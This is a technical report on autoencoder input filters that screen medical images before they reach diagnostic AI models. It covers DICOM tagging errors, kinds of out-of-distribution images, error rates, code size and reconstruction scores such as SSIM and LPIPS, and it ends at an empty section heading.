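# Autoencoder filters for medical images: reconstruction error, threshold calibration and use in front of diagnostic AI

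## What an input filter is for and which images it should stop

A diagnostic AI model learns from one kind of medical image, such as frontal chest radiographs of adults or photographs of the retina, and tests of its accuracy normally use the same kind. An input filter checks each image before it reaches the model and either passes it on or withholds it. Such a filter can use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from that code. The autoencoder trains on images of the kind the diagnostic model should receive, in the hope that it will rebuild similar images well and others badly. The filter measures the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one, and withholds the image if the error exceeds a threshold. Researchers call images of the expected kind in-distribution and others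 out-of-distribution (OOD).

OOD images get into the stream more easily than one might think. Between 2018 and 2020 a team in Vietnam collected more than 100,000 chest X-rays from the archives of two Hanoi hospitals to make a public data set. As Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *VinDr-CXR*, report, the collection turned out to include many images that did not belong, among them pictures of other body parts whose file tags were wrong. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution detection with in-distribution voting*, spelled out what a file like that would do in a working clinic. A knee radiograph with a chest tag goes to the model that looks for lung disease, and the model reads it. (The knee is their own illustration. Nguyen and colleagues do not list the body parts they found.)

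CheXnet, a well-known chest X-ray classifier, has no output for "not a chest". The original version gives 14 scores, one for each finding, such as pneumonia or pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can collapse it). Even if it correctly found no lung disease in an X-ray of a knee, its output would look the same as for a healthy chest. Wollek and colleagues used a version with a 15th score for "no finding" and ran 11,580 radiographs of hands, arms and other body parts through it. They report that it classified every one as lung disease.

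Other models fail in the opposite direction. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers gave a foot radiograph to a different chest model, which returned "No finding". This reports healthy lungs when the image shows none, and the error is probably harder to notice than a false alarm. False alarms also do harm. Some hospitals use models to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, so a false finding in a knee scan can delay the reading for a patient with a real pneumothorax. Wollek and colleagues add that doctors who see a few such reports will stop trusting the model on real chest images too.

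### From the scanner to the diagnosis

Hospitals send medical images in a standard file format called DICOM. Each file holds the pixels and a header of labelled fields, called tags, which record details such as the scanner type, body part and examination name. After an examination, the scanner sends the files to the hospital's image archive, and routing software uses the tags to select which AI system, if any, gets a copy.

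The rules can be very simple. The rule for a hip-fracture model in *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* (2023) looked for a computed radiograph with the study description "PELVIS". *State of the AI* (2026) describes a larger program, DEWEY, that detects new examinations, sorts them by tag, starts the matching AI job and sends the result back to the archive. The system in *Bringing AI to the clinic* (2021) waits for the message that an examination is complete, then queries the archive for further details, because the message alone does not show whether the images suit the algorithm.

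Rules on tags work with text about the image. The filter comes after them and works with the image. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a survey of the field, write the decision as a function of a score *s*(*x*) for the image *x* and a threshold τ:

*G*(*x*) = 1 (reject) if *s*(*x*) > τ, and *G*(*x*) = 0 (accept) if *s*(*x*) ≤ τ.

An autoencoder filter usually scores an image by some measure of its reconstruction error. An accepted image goes on to the diagnostic model, which reports a finding. A rejected image goes to a person, who can read it, correct the tag or ask for a new exposure. A rejection means only that the image scored as unlike the filter's training images, and it is not a diagnosis.

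### Why file tags do not suffice

Hospitals need a filter largely because they can't rely on their image tags. The DICOM standard makes the body-part tag optional, as *Quality of DICOM header information for image categorization* (2002) pointed out, and many files still lack it. In the large hospital archive used in *Building RadiologyNET* (2024), the tag was empty in 59.4% of cases.

Even when the tag exists, it may be wrong. The best recent figures come from Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*. Two radiologists checked the body-part labels implied by the tags on some 389,000 radiographs from two institutions. They changed 3.9% of the labels at the first institution and 12.8% at the second, where the changes affected about 11,700 images from a single year. Some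 of these changes may reflect the study's own categories, which put lumbar spines under "abdomen", rather than tagging errors, so 12.8% is perhaps best read as an upper estimate of the error rate. The same radiologists also corrected the recorded direction of the X-ray beam on 3.3% of chest images at the first institution. In the data behind *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), the series description named a projection in only 56.5% of files, and relying on it would have mistaken a side view for a frontal one in 2.9% of those files.

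Many errors in the recorded body region arise because staff often choose a preset examination protocol at the scanner, and the preset implies a body part. *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* (2025) reports that this makes the body region one of the harder entries to get right in clinical work, since patients vary in build and the protocol that suits a patient is not always the one for the region being scanned.

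An image can be correctly tagged as a chest radiograph and still be unusable. For *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* (2025), researchers went through images that the American repository MIDRC had supplied as chest radiographs. By hand, they picked out some with inverted greys, some with at least half a lung missing, some with the head pointing the wrong way, and 13 that showed no anatomy.

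An ordinary classifier can check the pixels, but somebody has to define its categories beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to reject unsuitable images, and human readers then found some that it had missed. Mitsuyama and colleagues built a much bigger network, which sorted radiographs from an outside hospital into seven body-part categories with 98.5% accuracy. That might be enough for a hospital concerned only about knee images, but an image with no anatomy in it fits none of the seven categories. An autoencoder needs examples of the right images only. Salgado-Rivera, Zamora-Zamora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-CXR Inputs via Validation-Calibrated Thresholds in a Three-Level Convolutional Autoencoder*, give this as a reason for putting one in front of a chest X-ray system, along with the brittleness of rules that depend on tags. Whether the autoencoder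 also catches kinds of images that nobody listed has to be tested by experiment.

### Three kinds of OOD image

"Not the right kind of image" covers very different cases. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, sorted them by the stage at which something went wrong:

1. Images unrelated to the task. A wrist radiograph sent to a chest model belongs here, and so does an MRI scan or a holiday photograph.
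2. Images of the right subject that someone prepared wrongly. The chest example is a side view sent to a model that learned from frontal views. Blur, poor contrast and the wrong file format also count.
3. Correctly taken images of a kind missing from the training data, such as a good frontal chest radiograph showing a disease the model never saw.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Cao and colleagues class children's chest X-rays as wrongly prepared images when the model was trained on adults, although the X-rays may have been prepared correctly. Hong and colleagues use a parallel division into contextual, covariate and semantic shift. They count a child's X-ray as a covariate shift because it comes from a different group of patients, which seems the more natural description.

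Whether an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the diagnostic model. *VinDr-CXR* removed children's scans as outliers, while *PediCXR* (2023), a data set of children's chest X-rays, removed adults' scans.

The division matters because the mistakes have different consequences. Hong and colleagues compare a chest CT slice with a low-contrast chest radiograph, both sent to a model trained on radiographs of normal contrast. Any answer about the CT slice is meaningless, so they would reject the slice without hesitation. The low-contrast radiograph keeps many of the features the model relies on, so the model may well read it correctly, and stopping it could block a correct diagnosis.

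The unseen disease is the most awkward of the three. Nothing is wrong with the image, but the patient needs a human reader because the model has no label for the disease. Cao and colleagues simulated this by training a chest model on ten findings and holding back four others (enlarged heart, nodule, mass and pneumothorax) as unknown diseases. None of the detectors they tried could reliably pick these out.

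### Filters and lesion detectors

The same network, with the same error score and the same kind of threshold, can also be used to detect disease, which is easy to confuse with filtering inputs. In *Automated chest screening based on a hybrid model of transfer learning* (2018), an autoencoder learned from normal chest X-rays, and a reconstruction error above the threshold marked an image as abnormal. *Investigating Beta-Variational Convolutional Autoencoders for the Unsupervised Classification of Chest Pneumonia* (2023) used this approach to test for pneumonia. The researchers trained the network either only on images with pneumonia or only on images without it, and expected the other group to have the larger error.

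In those studies the autoencoder is the diagnostic tool. A high error is supposed to mean disease, so the training images must all be healthy, or at least all of one class. Hong and colleagues treat OOD detection as an auxiliary to another model, so they leave such work out of their survey, though they note that some papers use the same name for both.

A working lesion detector of this kind, placed in front of a pneumonia model, would hold back the patients with pneumonia and pass mostly healthy chests to the diagnostic model. An input filter has to accept every disease that the diagnostic model reads, so its training images have to include those diseases in all their ordinary variety. Roughly half of the images in ChestX-ray14, the public collection that CheXNet was trained on, show at least one finding.

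It also means that good results for a lesion detector are weak evidence about a filter. A lesion detector succeeds when a patch of diseased lung raises the reconstruction error. A filter should ignore the patch if the disease is pneumonia and the diagnostic model was trained on pneumonia, but reject the image if the model was never trained on the disease. Both images are frontal chest radiographs with an abnormality in the lung, so it is hard to separate them with a single error score.

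### Counting the errors

A filter can go wrong in two ways. Suppose it receives 200 in-distribution images and 50 OOD images (the numbers are invented):

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution images | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| OOD images | 8 | 42 | 50 |

The false rejection rate is the share of in-distribution images that the filter rejects, here 10 out of 200, or 5%. The false acceptance rate is the share of OOD images that it lets through, here 8 out of 50, or 16%. Each rate is a fraction of its own row's total, so neither changes if the hospital receives more or fewer OOD images of the same sort. Raising the threshold lowers the false rejection rate and raises the false acceptance rate.

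Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare filters without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD images rejected against the share of in-distribution images rejected at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random in-distribution image, with ties counting as half.

If four in-distribution images have scores 1, 2, 4 and 5, and three OOD images have scores 3, 6 and 9, there are twelve pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD image. The OOD images with scores 6 and 9 score higher than all four in-distribution images, and the one with score 3 scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The unguarded CheXnet got 0.5 in the test by Wollek and colleagues, as expected of a system that does not distinguish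 the two groups. A filter has a separate AUROC for each combination of in-distribution and OOD image sets, so a value near 1 on hand radiographs does not predict its value on an unfamiliar lung disease.

Published papers rarely use the terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance". They report false positives and false negatives, and they disagree about which class is positive. Wollek and colleagues treat the in-distribution class as positive, so their "false positive rate of 100%" means that the model accepted every OOD image. Salgado-Rivera and colleagues also treat the genuine chest radiograph as positive, so their false negatives are false rejections. Cao and colleagues treat the OOD image as positive, so their false negatives are false acceptances. "Sensitivity" can likewise mean the share of good images accepted or the share of bad images rejected. This report converts all these results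 to false rejections and false acceptances. The AUROC needs no conversion because it stays the same when the classes are swapped and the score is reversed.

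## How the autoencoder compresses and rebuilds an image

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder *f* converts an image *x*, a list of *n* pixel values, into a latent code *z* = *f*(*x*) with far fewer numbers. The decoder *g* uses only the code to compute a new image *x̂* = *g*(*z*) of the original size. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* (Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl, 2019) describes the code as a bottleneck that keeps the network from simply copying its input.

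Training needs no labels, because the correct output for each image is the image itself. The training program sends in-distribution images through both halves, measures how far each rebuilt image is from its original, and adjusts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. It repeats this many times. The usual measure of difference is the mean squared error (MSE), and for *N* training images the objective is:

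minimise (1/*N*) Σᵢ MSE(*x*ᵢ, *x̂*ᵢ), where MSE(*x*, *x̂*) = (1/*n*) Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)²

This formula does not involve OOD images. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) point out in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* that a network that copied every image exactly would get a perfect score in training and detect nothing. The filter therefore also depends on the code being too small to hold everything. Most of the code goes to features that recur in the training images, such as ribs and the outline of the heart, because rebuilding them slightly better lowers the error on thousands of images. Detail that is rare in training is left out of the code, so it is missing from the rebuilt image. An OOD image should consist largely of such detail and therefore be rebuilt badly.

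### A network for chest radiographs

Salgado-Rivera and colleagues built a small filter for chest radiographs that takes images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels. Its encoder has three stages, each with a convolution followed by a pooling step. The convolution slides small grids of weights over its input and computes a weighted sum of the values under each grid at every position. Pooling then keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height.

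| | Size | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| After stage 1 (32 filters) | 112 × 112 × 32 | 401,408 |
| After stage 2 (16 filters) | 56 × 56 × 16 | 50,176 |
| After stage 3 (8 filters): the code | 28 × 28 × 8 | 6,272 |

The decoder reverses the process using three transposed convolutions, which spread each value over a larger area. Each one doubles the width and height, bringing the image back to 224 × 224, and ordinary convolutions in between refine the result. A last convolution produces the three colour channels.

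The network has 25,731 parameters, very few for an image model, because the same filters are applied at every position in the image. The first stage, for example, has 32 filters, each with 3 × 3 × 3 weights and one offset, for a total of 896 parameters. The researchers trained the network on 78,484 images from ChestX-ray14, including images of diseased chests, and stopped when the error on a separate validation set had not improved for five passes through the data. Training took about 65 minutes on a desktop processor.

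According to the table, the encoder compresses the image by a factor of 24. But radiographs are grey, and if the three colour channels are copies of one grey image, the input holds only 50,176 separate values and the factor is 8, which is mild compression. Each 8 × 8 block of pixels has its own eight numbers in the code.

After three rounds of convolution and pooling, each of the code's 28 × 28 positions depends on a patch of only 22 × 22 pixels in the original image. No part of the code describes the chest as a whole, so the network learns to rebuild small patches of radiograph, wherever they lie.

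### An example with two pixels

The principle is easier to see in images of two pixels. Suppose the code is a single number and both pixels are equal in every training image, so each image is a point (*a*, *a*) with *a* between 0 and 1. (*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) uses training points on the same diagonal line.) The network can rebuild every training image exactly if the encoder averages the two pixels and the decoder writes that average twice. The image (0.7, 0.7) becomes the code 0.7 and comes back as (0.7, 0.7), with no error.

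When the autoencoder receives the image (1, 0), the code is 0.5 and the rebuilt image is (0.5, 0.5). Each pixel is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25. A slightly noisy in-distribution image such as (0.6, 0.5) is rebuilt as (0.55, 0.55), with an error of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller. A threshold of 0.01 would separate the two images.

The code keeps the average brightness of the two pixels, which varied across the training images, and drops the contrast between them, which did not vary. The error for any image (*x*₁, *x*₂) is ((*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2)², which measures how far the image lies from the diagonal. The error is therefore zero even for a point far out along the diagonal, such as (5, 5).

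This network is linear, meaning that it only multiplies and adds. For the purposes of a filter, a linear autoencoder trained on squared error is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), the standard statistical method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Here the first such direction is the diagonal. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (2018) states that the network finds the same subspace as PCA but generally not the same weights. Bouman and Heskes show that this difference doesn't affect the error, because the encoder may mix the components in any reversible way and the decoder undoes the mixing.

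PCA uses only the covariances between pixels, which measure how pairs of pixels vary together. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) describes data with a pattern that does not appear in the covariances, which a nonlinear autoencoder can find but a linear one misses. Networks for images include nonlinear steps, such as the pooling described above, so they can fit sets of images that form curves or more complicated shapes than a straight line.

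### How large the code should be

With a code of two numbers, the two-pixel network could copy every image, including (1, 0), so it would not detect any out-of-distribution images. If the training images had filled the whole square instead of the diagonal, a code of one number would have been too small, and the network would have reconstructed many in-distribution images poorly. The right code size depends on how much the in-distribution images vary.

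Cai and colleagues turned this into a theory, using entropy, the average amount of information needed to specify an image of a given kind. They had lesion detectors in mind, so their normal images *X*ₙ are healthy ones, and they treat a diseased image *X*ₐ as a healthy image with a lesion added. The ideal code *Z* would carry all the information in the healthy anatomy and none about the lesion. In their notation, where *H* is entropy and *I* is the information that the code shares with the image:

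*I*(*X*ₙ; *Z*) = *H*(*X*ₙ) and *I*(*X*ₐ; *Z*) = *H*(*X*ₙ)

The decoder would then return a healthy version of a diseased image, and the reconstruction error would match the lesion exactly. Ordinary training promotes only the first condition. To get closer to the second, the researchers propose reducing the entropy of the code until it matches that of the normal images. The simplest way to do this is to use fewer numbers in the code.

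They also prove that a code less than half as long as the layer before it cannot pass on every input unchanged. The same is true of any code shorter than that layer, because a product of matrices that passes through *d* numbers has rank at most *d* and cannot equal the identity in more than *d* dimensions. Ruling out exact copies does not guarantee that the filter works, though, because it fails whenever an OOD image is rebuilt about as accurately as the in-distribution ones.

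To test the theory, Cai and colleagues trained autoencoders on healthy images of 64 × 64 pixels, with codes of 1 to 128 numbers, and measured how well the error picked out diseased images. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedIAnomaly*, a larger comparison by an overlapping team, added other kinds of image, including photographs of skin. There the network trained on ordinary moles and had to pick out six other kinds of skin lesion. The AUROCs for some of the sizes were:

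| Numbers in the code | Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | Brain MRI (Brain Tumor) | Skin photographs (ISIC2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.758 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.755 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.745 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.678 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.610 |

On chest X-rays the best code had only four numbers. A larger code had spare capacity, which the network used to rebuild the lesions too. In a filter this would cause false acceptances. Brain scans needed about 32 numbers, which the researchers attributed to the greater variety of healthy brain slices. With a single number the network could no longer rebuild healthy brains properly, and the AUROC fell below chance because the tumour images usually had the smaller error. A filter with too small a code would have large errors on good images too, so no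 threshold would separate them well from OOD images.

The code size of four in this table is not a sound choice for a filter. A filter's in-distribution images include diseased ones, so they carry more information than healthy images alone and presumably need a larger code. The theory also treats a diseased image as a healthy one with something added, which does not describe an image of a foot sent to a chest filter.

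The skin photographs, which did best with the largest codes, may be the better guide. According to *MedIAnomaly*, this is because autoencoders rebuild images of a wholly different category badly at any code size, so a larger code helps only the in-distribution images. That is plausible for an image of a foot among chest images, but the evidence is thin. Photographs of moles and melanomas are both close-ups of skin, and autoencoders of every size did worse than chance on the other data set of this type, which contains microscope images of tissue.

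There is also no accepted way to choose the code's size in advance. Cai and colleagues picked the best size by looking at the test results, a practice they call undesirable. A hospital that cannot foresee its OOD images could not use this method. Salgado-Rivera and colleagues use a code of 6,272 numbers, far larger than any in the table, and report no trials of other sizes.

Their code is also a grid that preserves the layout of the image, whereas the codes in the table are plain lists of numbers, any of which can depend on the whole image. Baur, Denner and colleagues (2020), in *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images*, note that grids can give better reconstructions of high-resolution brain scans, but better reconstructions do not always mean better detection. When the *MedIAnomaly* researchers replaced a list of 16 numbers with a 4 × 4 grid, the AUROC fell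 from 0.859 to 0.551 on the brain tumour images and hardly changed on the RSNA chest X-rays. They suspect that a grid gives every region the same space in the code, regardless of how much there is to describe.

### Variants of the autoencoder

Many researchers have tried to improve on the plain autoencoder by constraining the code in other ways or by sharpening the rebuilt image.

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder produces a mean and a variance for each number in the code. The network draws a random code from that distribution and rebuilds the image from it. The objective gains a second term:

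reconstruction error + λ × *D*(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

Here *q* is the distribution that the encoder produces, *p* is a fixed distribution, typically a standard normal, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *q* is from *p*. The weight λ sets how strongly training pulls the codes of in-distribution images towards one region. A stronger pull usually makes the rebuilt image blurrier.

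Adversarial training adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish two kinds of input while the autoencoder learns to make them indistinguishable. In an adversarial autoencoder, the discriminator compares codes with random samples from the chosen distribution, which replaces the divergence term. The filter can then use an improbable code, as well as a large reconstruction error, as a sign of an anomaly. Beggel and colleagues tested both signals on small pictures of clothes, with T-shirts as the in-distribution class and pullovers as the anomalies. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of correct decisions in each class, was 0.72 with the error alone, 0.73 with the code alone and 0.80 with both. In other designs, such as the VAE-GAN, the discriminator compares rebuilt images with real ones, which pushes the decoder towards sharper images.

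*CVAD* (Guo, Gichoya and colleagues, 2021) uses two cascaded VAEs. The main VAE rebuilds the coarse image. The second takes intermediate results from the main encoder and decoder and supplies the fine detail, and the network adds the two outputs. After the VAEs are trained, a discriminator learns to tell original images from rebuilt ones, which stand in for OOD images because none are available for training. The anomaly score is the average of the VAEs' rescaled training loss (reconstruction error plus divergence) and the discriminator's estimate of how likely the image is to be OOD.

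The two parts of that score fail on different images. When Guo and colleagues trained on healthy chest X-rays and tested on skin photographs, the VAEs had an AUROC of 0.517 and the discriminator 0.809. When they trained on benign skin lesions and tested on radiographs of vena cava filters (metal devices that catch blood clots), the VAEs reached 0.995 and the discriminator only 0.055. The combined score did well in both tests, with AUROCs of 0.803 and 0.978. They rescaled the loss using its smallest and largest values over the whole data set. A hospital would need to change this step because a working filter receives images one at a time.

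It is less clear whether VAEs and adversarial training improve on a plain autoencoder. In tests by Cai and colleagues, a plain autoencoder with the best code size matched or beat a VAE at picking out diseased images on all four data sets. This comparison favors the plain autoencoder, because they used the test results to tune its code size but not the VAE's. But even when both used codes of 16 numbers, the VAE did barely better, with an AUROC of 0.679 against 0.675 on the RSNA chest X-rays. Adversarial training had larger effects in *MedIAnomaly*, in both directions. GANomaly, an adversarially trained autoencoder that compares the codes of the original and rebuilt images, raised the AUROC on the RSNA images to 0.800 but lowered it from 0.826 to 0.599 on one set of brain scans.

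### OOD images in the training data

Training any of these networks assumes that the training set contains no OOD images. Large hospital archives may well include some, as the Hanoi collection showed with its images tagged as the wrong body part. If OOD images get into the training set, training optimizes the network to rebuild them too.

In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI using Deep Learning*, Behrendt, Bengs and colleagues (2022) tested how adding tumour scans to a training set of healthy brains affects tumour detection. The AUROC was 0.935 with only healthy brains in the training set. It fell to 0.889 with about 3% tumour scans, 0.835 with 6% and 0.804 with 12%. The added scans came from the same collection as the tumour scans in the test, so this is probably close to the worst case. By analogy, including knee images in a chest training set should make a filter more likely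 to accept knees, with perhaps a smaller effect for skin photographs.

Rare detail gets lost only while the code is tight or the training is short, which is why 3% is enough. Beggel and colleagues explain this by the course of training. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten zeros with 5% twos mixed in. The zeros dominated at first because there were more of them, and their error fell quickly. Once it was small, the zeros caused only small adjustments to the network, while the badly rebuilt twos still caused large ones. The twos then drove the training, and in the end the network rebuilt both digits about equally well. Stopping early would have kept the gap in error between the digits, but at that point the network did not yet rebuild the zeros accurately.

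One remedy is to remove suspicious images during training. Every five passes through the data, Behrendt and colleagues dropped the scans whose error exceeded the current average by a set factor, between 1.3 and 1.5. This clearly helped with 6% and 12% contamination. But at every setting they dropped more healthy scans than diseased ones, and some of those healthy scans seemed merely unusual, especially those of older patients. This is a problem for an input filter, because a network that never trains on the brains of old people is likely to reject them later.

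Checking the images by hand avoids this, but it is slow, and researchers often don't make clear how much they did. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of 33 studies, found that the studies reported the screening of their training data inconsistently. Salgado-Rivera and colleagues describe no screening of their 78,484 chest radiographs.

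## How the difference between two images becomes one score

The autoencoder returns an image, but the filter needs a single number to compare with the threshold. Most scores are computed by comparing the original and rebuilt images place by place to produce an error map, then averaging the map. No autoencoder rebuilds even a good image exactly, so a useful score has to rise for OOD images by more than it varies among in-distribution ones.

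### Absolute and squared error

The simplest error map holds the difference in brightness at each pixel. Averaging the squares of these differences gives the mean squared error already used in training, and averaging their sizes gives the mean absolute error (MAE):

MAE(*x*, *x̂*) = (1/*n*) Σⱼ |*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ|

With pixel values from 0 to 1, one pixel that is off by 0.5 adds as much to the absolute error as 25 pixels that are each off by 0.02. The same pixel adds 0.25 to the sum of squared errors, while the 25 others together add only 0.01. Squared error therefore depends mostly on a few large differences and gives less weight to many small ones than absolute error does.

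Neither measure accounts for how the errors are arranged. You could scramble the pixels of both images in the same way and get the same result. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, showed why this matters using a photograph of a boat. They distorted it in five ways and adjusted each distortion until the squared error was about 210, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. One version had every pixel shifted by the same amount, roughly 14 grey levels, and kept all its detail, while another was blurred and permanently lost some detail.

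### How averaging hides small faults

Suppose a radiograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains a foreign object of 20 × 20 pixels, which the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Suppose also that each of the object's pixels is off by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.04 (all the numbers in this example are illustrative). The object covers 400 of 50,176 pixels, so it adds

400 × 0.04 / 50,176 ≈ 0.0003

to the mean. If in-distribution images have a mean squared error of 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0005, the object moves the image up by about 0.6 standard deviations. Plenty of good images would score higher. The same error of 0.04 spread over the whole image would move it by 80 standard deviations.

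Averaging does little harm when the whole image is of the wrong kind. In *Revisiting Medical Image Retrieval via Knowledge Consolidation*, Nan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added a reconstruction-error check to a search engine for CT images, with mean absolute error as the score. Of 500 out-of-distribution test images, including retina photographs, brain MRI and everyday pictures, the system recognised 402 with the check, compared with 87 using its search codes alone.

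One remedy for small faults is to average only the largest errors. The network in *Tensor-to-Tensor Models with Fast Iterated Sum Features* (2025) produces an error map of 28 × 28 values, and the score is the mean of the ten highest. In the radiograph above, the mean over the 400 pixels with the largest errors would be at least 0.04, however large the image. But good images also have some badly rebuilt pixels, especially along edges, and this type of score depends only on such pixels.

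### Why pixel error depends on brightness

Even within the error map, a fault may not stand out. Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, worked out when this happens. Take an ideal autoencoder that replaces a lesion with healthy tissue. At a pixel inside the lesion, the error is

|*x*ⱼ − (*h*ⱼ + *e*ⱼ)|

where *x*ⱼ is the lesion's grey value, *h*ⱼ is the value healthy tissue would have had there, and *e*ⱼ is the network's ordinary rebuilding error. If the lesion is about as bright as the tissue it replaces, only the ordinary error is left. A lesion of 0.45 over tissue of 0.40 gives an error of about 0.05, and the edge of the skull, rebuilt a pixel out of place, can easily exceed that.

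Meissen and colleagues tested this on MRI scans of healthy brains by pasting in a uniform disc with a radius of 20 pixels. They imitated the ideal autoencoder by blurring the original healthy image. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to the disc, recall is the share of the disc's pixels that get flagged, and an area of 1 is perfect. Even slight blurring made the area drop sharply for discs with grey values between 0.2 and 0.6. The average brain pixel had a value of 0.446, near the middle of that range.

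Texture made no difference. Randomly shuffling the pixels inside the disc, instead of painting it one colour, destroyed the anatomy there but hardly changed the average brightness. The result was about the same as for a uniform disc of grey value 0.44. Tissue distortions made by pulling pixels towards or away from the centre of the disc were harder still to detect.

Reducing the blur with a better autoencoder does not necessarily help. Meissen and colleagues tested this by training several real autoencoders. Larger codes helped when the network received the healthy image, which is the idealised case. When it received the image with the disc in it, larger codes did worse, because the networks that rebuilt brains more accurately also rebuilt the disc.

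These experiments tested how well a fault could be located, which a filter need not do. But a filter's score is usually the average of the same map, so a fault that is faint in the map adds little to the score. The blind spot may well be wider in radiographs. When Meissen and colleagues adjusted the brain images to spread their greys evenly over the whole range, the drop in performance spread over the whole range too. *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023) gives a clinical example: reconstruction error might work for a large haemorrhage on a head CT but work poorly for ischaemia (tissue short of blood), which differs much less in brightness.

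### Structural similarity

Wang and colleagues proposed the structural similarity index (SSIM) as an alternative to pixel error. It compares small windows of the two images, for example 7 × 7 pixels, and asks three things about each pair. Let μ be the mean brightness in a window, σ the standard deviation of its pixels, and σ with two subscripts the covariance between the windows. Then:

- luminance: *l* = (2μₓμᵧ + *k*₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + *k*₁)
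- contrast: *c* = (2σₓσᵧ + *k*₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + *k*₂)
- structure: *s* = (σₓᵧ + *k*₂/2) / (σₓσᵧ + *k*₂/2)

*y* is the rebuilt image, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are small constants, such as 0.0001 and 0.0009, that prevent division by zero. SSIM is the product *l* × *c* × *s*, averaged over all windows. It equals 1 for identical images, so a filter uses 1 − SSIM as its score.

Two windows with the same squared error can have very different SSIM values. Suppose the original window has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1. If the rebuilt window has the same pattern but is 0.1 brighter throughout, the squared error is 0.01 and the SSIM is 0.98. If the rebuilt window is a flat grey of 0.4, the squared error is also 0.01, but the contrast term falls to 0.08, which lowers the SSIM. In Wang and colleagues' boat photographs, SSIM was 0.99 for the brightness-shifted version and 0.71 for the blurred one.

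This makes SSIM sensitive to faults that pixel error misses, at least in industrial inspection. Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity to Autoencoders*, looked for defects in woven fabric. Squared error easily detected metal pins on the cloth, which differed sharply in brightness, but had trouble with a cut in the weave. SSIM detected both. On images of nanofibres, pixel-level AUROC rose from 0.688 to 0.966 when they switched to SSIM for both training and scoring, so the change in scoring may not explain the whole improvement.

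SSIM penalizes a shift in brightness only slightly, so an overexposed image with intact anatomy may score well. Autoencoders also tend to smooth away fine texture in good images, which lowers the SSIM of those images and can make a real fault harder to detect. The folds of a brain are harder for an autoencoder to learn than the repeating pattern of fabric.

### Learned perceptual distance

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the images after a neural network has processed them. The network is usually one that already knows how to classify everyday photographs. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, and its later layers to larger patterns. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, define the distance as

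*d*(*x*, *x̂*) = Σₗ (1/*P*ₗ) Σₚ ‖*w*ₗ ⊙ (φₗₚ(*x*) − φₗₚ(*x̂*))‖²

where φₗₚ is the list of the network's responses in layer *l* at position *p*, scaled to length 1, and *P*ₗ is the number of positions in that layer. The weights *w*ₗ set how much each response counts (⊙ means multiplying item by item). Zhang and colleagues fitted them to human judgements.

Researchers showed people a small patch of a photograph with two distorted versions and asked which was closer to the original. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Squared error matched their choices 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%, so SSIM had no advantage over squared error. Three classification networks reached between 67.0% and 68.9% before any fitting of weights. The networks' responses were also more sensitive to blur than SSIM was.

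LPIPS therefore matches human judgement of photographs moderately better. This is only indirectly useful for a filter, because the photographs included no radiographs and a change that people would hardly notice may cause a diagnostic model to err. Tests on medical images are needed to show whether LPIPS works on them.

### Six scores compared on brain MRI

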